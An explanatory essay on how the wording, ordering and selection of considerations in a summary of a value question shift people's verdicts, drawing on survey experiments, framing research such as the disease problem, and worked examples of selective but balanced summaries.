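# How the summary of a value question shapes the human verdict

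## Why value questions are shortened, and why the shortening can matter

A value question is about what is good, what is right, or how much of one good thing is worth giving up for another, and facts alone do not settle it. Governments, courts, companies and pollsters regularly put such questions to people, but rarely in full. Somebody first writes a shorter version, such as a ballot title, a briefing paper, a survey item or, more recently, an AI-generated summary. The *decider* is the person or group who has to answer, the *summarizer* is the person or AI that shortens the question, and the *verdict* is the decider's answer to the question as presented. Survey researchers and psychologists have measured for decades how much the verdict depends on the presentation.

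In a well-known 1948 experiment, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send news back to their home countries, and 37 percent said yes. Interviewers first asked other respondents whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Of these respondents, 73 percent then said yes to admitting Communist reporters. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the result in 1950, and Stark, Silber and colleagues used it as a starting point for *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (2018).

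Stark and colleagues attribute the jump to a norm of evenhandedness. Someone who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters finds it awkward to refuse Russia's reporters the same treatment. They expect the effect only if the respondent accepts the norm, prefers one of the two parties, and had not already thought of the norm when answering the first question. The earlier question raised a *consideration*, a single reason or fact that counts for or against an answer, which many people accepted once they noticed it, but it supplied no new fact about Communist reporters. It is therefore hard to say which figure is distorted, and the 73 percent may well be the more thoughtful answer.

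The effect was considerably smaller when Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980. Smith broke their data down further in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, and his counts imply that about 57 percent would admit Communist reporters when that question came first and about 76 percent when it came second, a gap of 19 points compared with 36 in 1948. (These figures follow his text, because the column headings in his table seem to be reversed.) The effect also shrank in a related experiment. In 1947, support for letting businesses give money to political campaigns rose from 14 to 24 percent when a question about labor unions came first. Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues found shifts of only 4 to 6 points in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and no reliable shift in Germany, Norway and Sweden, where respondents did not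 favor one kind of donor over the other.

The reporters are also an extreme case. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, thought that pairs of questions linked by a norm probably produce the strongest context effects. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, noted that researchers had often found no order effect even between closely related questions. Still, some effects on plain value questions have held up well. In 1979, 61 percent of Americans supported legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children, but only 48 percent did after a question about abortion in the case of a serious birth defect. When Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment, the same change of order lowered support by about 10 points in Gallup's American sample and about 21 in each of two German samples, with no detectable effect in Japan.

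### Why somebody has to cut, and what they choose

A question such as how much a society should give up to protect a wetland involves many kinds of value. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, examined surveys in which people price such goods, and pointed out that the goods can have scientific, aesthetic, religious, symbolic, recreational, life-support and monetary value. Each kind has its own facts and uncertainties, and nobody can hold all of them in mind while deciding.

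If the summarizer handed over the whole file, the decider would shorten it instead. Gregory and colleagues reviewed research in which people used simplifying strategies as a problem grew more complex, typically without being aware of it, and relied on fewer pieces of information than they said they did. A long value question therefore gets shortened either way, but the summarizer's choice affects who shortens it and whether anyone else can inspect the result. The statistician D. Holt, in the discussion printed with Kalton and Schuman's review, suspected that the "gross oversimplification of issues" might cause some of the large effects in surveys. If he was right, the summary matters most when the summarizer has had to leave out the most.

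The result of the cutting is a *framing*, one particular way of presenting the question. Four choices go into it.

The summarizer has to choose how to word the question. Two texts that state the same facts and options in different words are *equivalent framings*, for example when one describes a health program by the lives it saves and the other by the lives lost. In practice, a change of wording often also introduces a reason for choosing one option. Schuman and Presser found in 1981 that more Americans approved of allowing a speech against religion when the question contained the word "freedom". According to the University of Mannheim's *New publication* notice, later experiments found the same effect in the United States but in only some of ten other countries.

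A summarizer must also choose which considerations to include. An *emphasis framing* stresses some considerations over others, which changes the content as well as the wording. Kalton and Schuman compared ways of mentioning the other side of an issue. Adding a token "or oppose" to "Do you favor X?" made little difference in most experiments. Spelling out a real alternative, as in "Do you favor X or Y?", often changed the answers a great deal. They accepted that in several cases the alternative had introduced new issues and so changed the choice itself.

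The options offered also affect the answers. Schuman and Presser asked people what they most prefer in a job, giving some a list of five answers and letting the others reply freely. With the list, 59 percent chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment and 17 percent chose chances for advancement. In the free replies, the nearest categories drew 21 percent and 2 percent, and nearly 60 percent fitted nothing on the list. Whether "no opinion" is an option matters too. About 30 percent of respondents gave a view on proposed laws that few if any of them could have heard of, and an explicit "no opinion" option cut that to 10 percent or less. Power over which options reach the decider, and in what order, is called *agenda control*.

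The remaining choice concerns order, defaults and layout. A default is the option that takes effect if the decider does nothing, and *choice architecture* is the general term for how the options are arranged. Reordering the answers an interviewer read aloud shifted the results of four simple opinion questions by only about 2 percent. Other changes of arrangement have had much larger effects, even on a question of fact. In one telephone survey, interviewers asked about family income in steps, starting from "more than $5,000" and going up, and 37.5 percent of respondents reported $15,000 or more. When the steps started from $25,000 and went down, 63.7 percent reported $15,000 or more.

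### Constructed preferences

The question in the income example has a right answer, which a researcher could look up in pay records. Kalton and Schuman distinguished factual questions from others by whether each person's answer could, in principle, be checked against a true value from another source. Opinions about abortion or reporters have no such value, so a researcher can only give different versions of the question to comparable groups, a method known as the split ballot, and see whether the answers agree. If they disagree, the researcher usually cannot tell from the experiment which version was better.

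*Measuring Labile Values*, a report on values that change easily, says that where people hold no well-formulated values, the method of asking may do much to shape the values they express. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), the online edition of a 1980 chapter by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, describes the opposite assumption as "an article of faith" among those who study judgments of value. They assume that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, and that methods of asking are "neutral tools" that carry those opinions to the researcher without adding anything. But the person who asks can induce random error, systematic error or unduly extreme judgments. Only systematic error is much use to someone who wants to steer the verdict, because random error scatters verdicts in all directions.

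Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic later gave a reason to expect this in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2012). They argued that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to build specific preferences out of more basic values, and they look for cues as they do it. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms in this way while answering, from whatever cues are at hand, instead of recalling a settled view. Gregory and colleagues concluded that people who design environmental surveys should work as architects who help to build a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists who uncover one.

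The clearest evidence Gregory and colleagues cite is a 1979 study by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which asked people to judge how serious a loss to society a death from each of 34 causes is, by comparing it with a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The two groups gave almost identical multipliers, although the second group's should have been a hundred times larger if people already had a dollar value for such deaths in mind. The average for a death from alcohol was 0.91 times the standard in the first group and 0.89 in the second, or about $910,000 and $8,900. Yet the two groups largely agreed on how the causes compared with one another (the correlation was 0.94). The respondents seem to have had a fairly stable sense of which deaths are worse, and to have taken the dollar value from the question. Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that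 there may be other explanations.

So the older view and the constructive one can both be right about the same person, depending on what one asks. Gregory and colleagues arranged goods by how much experience people have of buying them. Groceries come first, and their prices represent preferences fairly well. Appliances, cars and homes follow, and at the far end are clean air, wilderness and endangered species, which people may feel strongly about without having a price in mind. Surveys that ask what people would pay roughly match market prices where a market exists, but where there is none, even the ranking can depend on the method. In one set of studies, people would pay more for a better camera or video recorder than for cleaner air when they priced each separately, but preferred the cleaner air when they chose between the two.

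The distinction Gregory and colleagues drew concerns money, but something like it probably holds for other value questions. A person who made up their mind about abortion long ago has an answer to recall, and the neutral view fits them well enough. Someone weighing a river against a few hundred jobs for the first time mostly has no answer to recall. Smith found a hint of this difference in a survey that asked about grievances, such as whether the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, either before or after asking about confidence in major companies. Among people in the middle of the grievance scale, asking about grievances first lowered the share with a great deal of confidence by 23 percentage points. The share fell by 6 points among the most aggrieved and rose by about 12 among the least aggrieved. Smith suspected that the middle group included many people without fixed attitudes, whom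 the question order could sway more easily. But the groups were small, with 40 to 110 people each, and he found no other signs of weak attitudes in the middle group when he looked for them.

### Three claims about the summary

People who worry about summaries tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the summary influences the verdict, meaning that some deciders would have answered differently had they read another version. The exception is a *consistent decider*, who would give the same verdict under every framing tested. An *invariance check* tests whether the verdict stays the same when the question is framed in other ways. The split ballot does this for groups, and the reporter experiment alone is enough to establish the claim for at least some questions.

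A stronger claim is that the summary *decides* the verdict, regardless of what the decider already thought. The 1948 figures count against this for individuals. If hearing about the American reporters first turned nobody against the Communist ones, then 37 percent would have said yes in either order, 27 percent would have said no in either order, and the order determined the answer for the remaining 36 percent. But if the United States had put the question to a majority vote, one order would have kept the Communist reporters out and the other would have let them in by a wide margin. An influence that does not change most people's answers can still decide a group's verdict if opinion is close enough to evenly split. The shift of about 5 points that Stark and colleagues found on business donations would overturn only a close vote.

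The strongest claim is that the summarizer can *choose* which verdict results. This requires knowing in advance which way a change will push the verdict and roughly how far, and the survey literature gives little reason to think that researchers knew. Smith counted nearly 100 studies of question order and still found no agreed theory of when the effects appear. In his grievance example, the same order pushed people at opposite ends of the scale in opposite directions. Schuman and his colleagues found the abortion effect by accident. A summarizer who could test many drafts on similar people beforehand could learn some of this without a theory, but the available framings would still limit which verdicts were possible. In 1948, question order could bring approval to 37 percent or to 73, but not to 95.

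## Different words for the same facts

An equivalent framing leaves every fact and option in place, so it should matter less than any other change a summarizer can make. Theories of rational choice assume that it does not matter at all, because a person's preferences should not depend on how the options are described. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, calls this assumption description invariance. The best-known experiment against it, reported in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), gave students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia a problem about an epidemic.

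### The disease problem

The students read that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease, which would kill 600 people if nobody acted. They chose between a program with a certain result and one that was a gamble. One group of 152 read the results as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them as deaths.

| Wording | Sure program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72 percent chose this) | 1/3 probability that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 that nobody will (28 percent) |
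| Deaths | 400 people will die (22 percent) | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that all 600 will (78 percent) |

If 200 of the 600 live, then 400 die, so both rows describe the same sure program and the same gamble. Support for the sure program still fell by 50 points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

They explained it with prospect theory, a model of risky choice they had published in 1979. In the older model, expected utility theory, people work out how good each possible outcome would be and weight it by its probability. In prospect theory, people first settle on a reference point, an outcome that counts as zero, and then value the other outcomes as gains or losses from it. The wording of the disease problem supplies the reference point. "200 people will be saved" encourages readers to start from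 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while "400 people will die" encourages them to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

Each additional gain or loss counts for less than the one before. The difference between winning $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and $120, and losses work the same way. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 seems less valuable than saving 200 for certain. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the same pattern favors the gamble. Six hundred deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is easier to accept than 400 certain deaths.

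Suppose the value of a number of lives is its square root. This choice is arbitrary, but it makes each additional life count for less. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or about 8.2. Counted as losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth two-thirds of −24.5, or about −16.3. The sure program therefore has the higher value when the outcomes are counted as lives saved, and the gamble does when they are counted as deaths.

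Tversky and Kahneman add that people give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should, which makes the gamble less attractive when the outcomes are gains and less frightening when they are losses. They also hold that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, but that isn't needed here, because the outcomes in each version are either all gains or all losses, so any extra weight on losses applies to both programs alike.

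A summarizer can also make a risk look like a certainty. In another epidemic question, most respondents thought a sure loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80 percent chance of losing 100, but preferred a 10 percent chance of losing 75 to an 8 percent chance of losing 100. Tversky and Kahneman then reworded the second choice. They told people that there was a 10 percent chance that the disease came from a dangerous virus, and described the programs only for that case, as a sure loss of 75 lives or an 80 percent chance of losing 100. The overall chances were still 10 and 8 percent, but people now answered as they had when the loss of 75 lives was certain.

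Prospect theory lets a summarizer predict which way a wording will push deciders, which the research on question order mostly could not do. The theory predicts that they will choose the cautious option when outcomes are described as gains, and gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. The credit-card industry seems to have worked out the general idea for itself. When lawmakers considered letting shops pass on the cost of card payments, the industry asked that the price difference be called a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge, because customers mind losing a discount less than paying a surcharge. The prediction is for groups, and the theory fits some individuals badly. Tversky and Kahneman described their effects as "large and systematic, although by no means universal".

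### How large the effect is

The disease problem has replicated, unlike a number of other findings in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated thirteen psychological effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, 25 of them in the United States. They removed the word "Asian", which Tversky and Kahneman had used to describe the disease, and replaced the United States with the participants' own country. The disease problem was one of the ten effects that clearly replicated, and the size of its effect varied little between samples. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, includes a 2021 experiment that found the same result with both real and invented diseases.

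Klein and colleagues also repeated Rugg's 1941 experiment, which is closer to an ordinary value question. When Rugg asked Americans whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, 62 percent said no, but when he asked whether it should forbid them, only 46 percent said yes. Not allowing a speech and forbidding it are the same policy, or very nearly, yet a majority supported it only when the question used "allow". The effect was larger in the newer samples than in the original, although its size varied more from place to place than that of the disease problem.

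*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments in which 49,564 participants judged a moral scenario described by either its good or its bad outcomes. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.50. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small by convention, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. But small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and many results fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that researchers or journals had left weaker results unpublished. When McDonald and colleagues added estimated results for 93 missing studies, the average fell to 0.22.

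On a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, a *d* of 0.50 means a gap of roughly 20 percentage points between the two wordings, and 0.22 means roughly 10. The gap in 1981 corresponds to a *d* above 1. The correction is uncertain because it relies on a guess about unpublished studies and because the published results vary widely. Changing the wording from good outcomes to bad ones probably moves the answers to a typical moral question by 10 to 20 points.

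Those questions may not be typical. McDonald and colleagues found an average effect of 0.55 for the original disease problem and 0.46 for all other scenarios, but 91 of the 127 results in the second group came from modified versions of the disease problem, with another catastrophe or a different number of lives. Only 25 of all the results came from scenarios in which no lives were at risk. Their average of 0.43 was not reliably different from the rest, but so few results are weak evidence that the effect carries over to questions about wetlands or free speech.

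The gap between two groups also does not measure how many people change their answer with the wording. Demaree-Cotton (2016) had subtracted one group's percentage from the other's in earlier studies, and concluded that about 80 percent of moral intuitions stay the same under a different framing. McDonald and colleagues object that this difference is not the chance that the framing determines a given person's judgment. It is only a minimum, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. The 1981 percentages would fit a population in which 50 percent of people change their answer with the wording, or one in which 94 percent do. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers have to give both wordings to the same people to find out how many switch. Only 19 of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues collected used this design.

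### Whether expertise or reflection helps

Schwitzgebel and Cushman have tested whether professional philosophers are less swayed than other people by how a moral question is presented. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012) found that the order of hypothetical cases affected philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's. In a later paper, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they added a test of wording and tried to give the philosophers every advantage.

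The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them with doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone answered two questions modeled on the disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown. One question described the outcomes as lives saved and the other described them as deaths. Half of the participants were also asked to consider arguments on both sides and how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case", and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first question was 77 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for the other half.

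On the question they saw first, 79 percent of the philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, and 32 percent when it was about lives saved. For the others, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. The gap was 47 points for philosophers and 40 for everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions to reflect did not reduce the effect of the wording. Of the philosophers, 62 percent said they already knew about framing effects, 13 percent claimed expertise on them, and 26 percent said they already had a stable opinion on the matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find a smaller effect in any of these groups, but the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

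The effects of order were just as persistent. Participants also judged two versions of the trolley problem, a well-known puzzle about killing one person to save five. In the Switch version, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push version, someone shoves a hiker into its path. The share of participants who gave the two acts the same moral rating was 24 percent when Switch came first and 45 percent when Push came first. Professors who specialized in ethics were no less affected. Some of them judged a version with a trapdoor instead of the push. When their responses were combined with those of the ethicists who judged Push, the share who rated the pair equally was 26 percent in one order and 56 percent in the other.

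General principles may be somewhat steadier than verdicts on cases. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Acceptance was 62 percent in one order and 46 percent in the other. In the later study, the figures were 62 and 59 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain, though the order still changed the philosophers' judgments of the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman said they found their main result surprising and were still inclined to think some level of expertise must help. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings on philosophers.

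### Whether the deciders are making a mistake

These results show an error only if the two wordings say the same thing. David Mandel has argued that they may not in the disease problem. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the sure program is better in the first version than in the second. If this explains the effect, precise wording should remove most of it. Joe and Leif (2013) reported a replication in which the effect survived precise wording, in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data also fit the explanation poorly. Their participants' choices split more evenly on the second question than on the first, although the wording, and so presumably its literal meaning, was the same in either position.

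Sher and McKenzie (2006) raise a deeper objection in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is, but a listener may still learn something from the speaker's choice between them. Sher and McKenzie therefore propose a stricter standard, information equivalence, which two descriptions meet only if the listener learns nothing relevant to the decision from that choice. They argue that a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only when the framings meet this standard.

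People's word choices carry information. In an experiment by McKenzie and Nelson, people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had been full to begin with, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that the cup was full earlier. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar explanation for why people rate ground beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". The first label suggests that ground beef is normally less lean, and the second that it is normally less fatty.

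The same reasoning can also apply to the disease problem. An official who writes that a program will leave 400 people dead, when they could have written that it will save 200, is probably not recommending it. Both versions include the gamble's good and bad outcomes, but for the sure program each gives either the number saved or the number who die, so any hint in the wording is mainly about the sure program. A reader who takes the hint is treating the summarizer as an informed adviser, which is often sensible.

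This explanation accounts well for the beef and the cup, where the listener lacks a fact that the wording helps to supply. It accounts less well for the philosophers. Someone who knows about framing effects and recognizes a textbook example has good reason to think that a researcher varied the wording on purpose and that it contains no advice. If the philosophers were responding to advice, those with this knowledge should have shifted less than the others, but they did not. McDonald and colleagues add that the objection has to be argued case by case and would not change their estimates of the size of the effect.

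Whether it is reasonable for deciders to respond to the wording may not matter much to who controls the verdict. If they follow the wording because they trust the person who chose it, a dishonest summarizer can exploit that trust with a description in which every word is true. On Sher and McKenzie's argument, the decider is not irrational, but the summarizer has as much influence as before and perhaps more responsibility for it.

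In *Against extensionality* (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez disputes the standard itself, the principle that a person who values something under one description should value it equally under any other description of the same thing. He thinks simple laboratory examples have made this principle, called extensionality, look more obvious than it is. In harder decisions, he argues, a framing can provide a reason that fits the person's own goals, and people have some control over which framing they adopt. Two people playing a game can each ask "What is best for me?" or "What is best for us?", and they may reasonably value the same move differently depending on which they ask.

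Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France shows the appeal of this view. The student could join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, who depended on him. Leaving would mean both fighting for his country and abandoning his mother. He could know that these were the same act and still admire it under one description and be ashamed of it under the other. It would be odd to call this a mistake in logic, because he had two conflicting reasons and each description brings out one of them.

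In the disease problem, by contrast, neither wording contains a reason that the other lacks. Anyone who knows that 600 people are at risk can work out by subtraction that saving 200 means 400 die. Bermúdez defends only some framing effects, as the full title of his article shows. His defense also works best for someone like the student, who has looked at the act under both descriptions before deciding. Someone who has read only one summary has seen only the description that the summarizer preferred. The student's example is also already somewhat like an emphasis framing, because "fighting for his country" and "abandoning his mother" bring different considerations to mind.

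### How far wording alone can move a verdict

Answers to the disease problem were easier to sway because its options are evenly balanced. On average, 400 people die under either program, so people have little to go on except their attitude to risk, and a slight push may be enough to change their choice. Most real value questions are less evenly balanced.

Even people with a clear preference can choose against it when the wording hides how it applies. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices about money at the same time, and 73 percent picked a pair of options that together gave a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent picked the pair that gave the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is better whether they win or lose. When another group saw the two pairs already added up, all 86 people took the better one.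 Adding up the options shows which answer was wrong in the money problem, but Tversky and Kahneman point out that in the disease problem it is not obvious which of the two preferences a person should give up, even after seeing both versions.

People's judgments seem harder to shift when they feel more strongly. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley cases, participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Pushing the hiker averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. Flipping the switch, which people rated closer to neutral, averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a change more than three times as large. This is only suggestive evidence that settled views are harder to shift, because the effect came from order, not wording. The philosophers who said their opinions were stable were also no steadier than the rest, though people may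 simply be poor judges of how settled their own views are.

The disease problem, in which the wording changes the answers of at least four or five people in ten, is near the top of the range. If the corrected average for moral judgments is about right, rewording a more ordinary question would shift the result by about 10 points. That could reverse a 54 to 46 majority, but not a 65 to 35 one.

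## Choosing which considerations the decider sees

A summarizer who has to cut forty reasons down to four must choose which four to keep. The result is an emphasis framing, which changes the reasons the decider sees and not only their wording. One summary of a plan to drain a wetland might cover the jobs and new housing, another might cover the birds and drinking water, and every sentence in both might be true.

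Someone who approves the plan after reading the first summary, but would have rejected it after reading the second, is not being inconsistent, because the two summaries contain different reasons. The disease problem's test of consistency therefore does not apply. A better test is whether a summary leads to the verdict the decider would give after weighing every consideration in the file. A summary that does is *faithful*. This standard is rough, because people who construct a preference on the spot might not reach the same verdict twice even after reading the whole file, but it can still identify some bad summaries.

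### Answering from whatever comes to mind

In a 1980 survey, the same Americans answered questions about relations with Russia and the level of government services twice, six months apart. Only 45 to 55 percent gave the same answer both times, and about 30 percent would have done so by chance. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) proposed that most people have several conflicting opinions on such matters. The political scientist Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on them and choose almost at random, while his critics thought that people have stable attitudes but that surveys measure them badly.

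Their model assumes that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, and that they answer a question by averaging across the considerations that are salient at that moment. It also assumes that salience is partly a matter of chance, but that a consideration is more likely to come to mind if the person has thought about it recently. Someone who has thought hard about an issue may average across many considerations, while someone who rarely thinks about it may answer from a single one.

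An invented case shows how much a summary could matter under these assumptions. Someone holds ten equally weighty considerations about a proposal, six for it and four against. They recall three at random and go with the majority. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 80 contain at least two considerations in favor, so this person says yes two times in three. If a summary mentions one of the four objections just before the question, that objection is certain to be among the three. The person then says yes only if the other two are both in favor, as they are in 15 of the 36 possible pairs, or about 42 percent. In a large group of such people, support would fall from about 67 percent to about 42 percent, reversing the majority, even though they had already thought of everything in the summary.

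Zaller and Feldman tested the model on a 1987 survey about job guarantees, aid to Black Americans and government services. Interviewers spoke to 457 people in May and to 360 of them again in June. Half the respondents answered each question and then immediately explained what had gone through their minds. The others first said what the main ideas in the question brought to mind, and then answered it. Across the two interviews, 36 to 48 percent of the first group showed some ambivalence on each issue, compared with about 75 percent of the second group, who had searched their memories more thoroughly. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

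People's remarks also correlated fairly well with their answers, averaging about 0.70 when the remarks came after the answer and about 0.40 when they came before it. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference to errors in recording the second group's answers. The lower figure may still be the better guide, because people who have just answered can pick remarks that justify what they said. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that neither correlation proves that the thoughts caused the answers.

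In a book published the same year, Zaller added to the model the assumption that people tend to reject arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. *Zaller's RAS Model*, a Masaryk University course handout, lists this assumption with the others. A summarizer should therefore have the least influence over well-informed partisans and the most over people who cannot tell which side an argument helps. Zaller later acknowledged that the model leaves out some "harder-to-shape attitudes".

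### Free speech or public safety

In the best-known experiment on emphasis framing, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, 1997) showed people one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free speech story were more tolerant of the Klan, and a second experiment with a simulated electronic news service had the same result.

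Adam Berinsky, Michele Margolis and Michael Sances repeated the experiment in an online survey in 2011. Respondents read an article that emphasized either the Klan's right to speak and the public's right to hear it, or the potential for violence, and then said whether a university should allow the rally. Nakamura and Imai (2026) reanalyzed the answers of 376 people in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* and found that the article about violence lowered support for the rally by about 36 percentage points. A change of wording probably shifts answers to a typical moral question by much less, 10 to 20 points, although the questions differ too much for a strict comparison.

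Some of the 376 were presumably not reading carefully. The survey included four questions to catch them, such as one about favorite colors that instructed respondents to select both red and green whatever their preference. These checks are imperfect, since people can pass by luck or fail by a slip. Using three of them together, Nakamura and Imai estimated that the effect was about 48 points among people who were really paying attention. The uncertainty is considerable, with a range of 34 to 62 points for the attentive and 27 to 45 for everyone. The estimate also assumes that, among people who are equally attentive and alike in age and gender, passing one check makes passing another no more likely. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that careful reading protects the decider from a one-sided summary. It may even make the summary's effect larger.

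Nelson and colleagues also studied how the news stories influenced people, and their findings complicate Zaller's account. The stories changed how important participants thought public order was, but the researchers found no difference between the stories in how readily ideas about free speech or public order came to mind. There should have been a difference if framing made certain considerations easier to recall. Participants seem to have had both considerations in mind after either story and to have weighed them differently depending on the story.

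If a summary works by making people forget the other side, a short reminder of the missing considerations should undo most of its effect. A reminder would do less if people remember the other side but have come to think it matters less. Both effects may occur, but the second is probably more important in familiar conflicts such as this one, where nearly everyone already knows the arguments.

The rally is not typical of political framing. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments and found that framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on political behavior. The effects were also small when people saw competing framings. This evidence is more reassuring about public debate, where opponents can answer each other, than about a decider who reads one summary and whose only action is to give a verdict.

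### Missing branches and split ones

The Klan experiment used considerations that most people could have supplied themselves. A decider who knows less about a question has to notice that something is missing, and an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) suggests that people are bad at this. The researchers used a *fault tree*, a diagram engineers use to list the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each kind of cause. The full version of their tree, for a car that won't start, had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures to start belonged to each branch.

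People who saw the full tree put about 8 failures in 100 under "all other problems" and about 39 under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. A second group saw a tree without those three branches. The missing causes still existed, so this group should have put about 47 failures under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches and put 23 failures under "all other problems", when the first group's answers implied 61. Both groups gave most of the missing share to the causes they could still see. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches, although they presumably knew about those causes.

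The participants were estimating facts, and people might be more alert when they judge what is right. But the last branch reminded the participants that other causes existed and gave them a place to put those causes. Readers of a summary usually don't get this help, since a paragraph that gives three reasons for closing a hospital, for example, seldom includes a line for all other reasons.

A summarizer can also shift the weights without leaving anything out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people thought a branch more important when the tree showed it as two branches. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt (1988) found a corresponding effect for values. They studied a method in which people compare options by dividing weight among the attributes that matter to the choice, such as a job's pay and security. When an attribute was split into two parts, people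 gave the parts more total weight than the whole had received, although the split should not have changed the total.

One likely explanation is that people start by dividing the total about equally among the items on a list and then adjust too little for the differences between them. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found that people's probability estimates leaned toward an equal division among whatever categories the researcher had chosen. If people assign weights the same way, an attribute that takes up one line of a four-line list starts at 25 percent, and splitting it into two lines raises its starting weight to 40 percent, since it now takes up two lines of five.

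A summary of a quarry plan could list noise, dust and truck traffic as three objections, or list "disturbance to neighbors" as one. Both versions cover the same harms, and neither way of counting is obviously correct. A rule against omissions would not catch a summarizer who grouped points to favor one side. Requiring equal numbers of points on each side would make such grouping more useful, because the summarizer could merge one side's strong points and use the freed places for weak ones.

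### Balanced summaries with opposite results

A summary can give the same number of reasons for and against a proposal and still be unfair. In an invented example, a decider weighs ten considerations about a proposal. The five in favor have weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 15. The five against have weights of 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 18. The difference is −3, so the decider narrowly rejects the proposal. The summarizer has room for two considerations on each side.

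| Summary | Weights in favor | Weights against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten considerations | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 6, 5, 4, 2, 1 | −3 |
| Heaviest two for, lightest two against | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | +6 |
| Lightest two for, heaviest two against | 2, 1 | 6, 5 | −8 |
| Heaviest two on each side | 5, 4 | 6, 5 | −2 |

Each of the three short summaries gives two true considerations from each side, but the decider would approve the proposal after reading one summary and firmly reject it after reading another. There are 100 ways to choose two considerations from each side. Of these, 59 lead to rejection, 28 to approval and 13 to a tie. An honest summarizer who picked at random would therefore produce an unfaithful summary about four times in ten, counting ties as unfaithful.

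More space reduces the problem slowly. With room for four considerations on each side, the summarizer could leave out the weakest reason in favor and the strongest one against, and the result would be +2. The summary would contain eight of the ten considerations in the full file.

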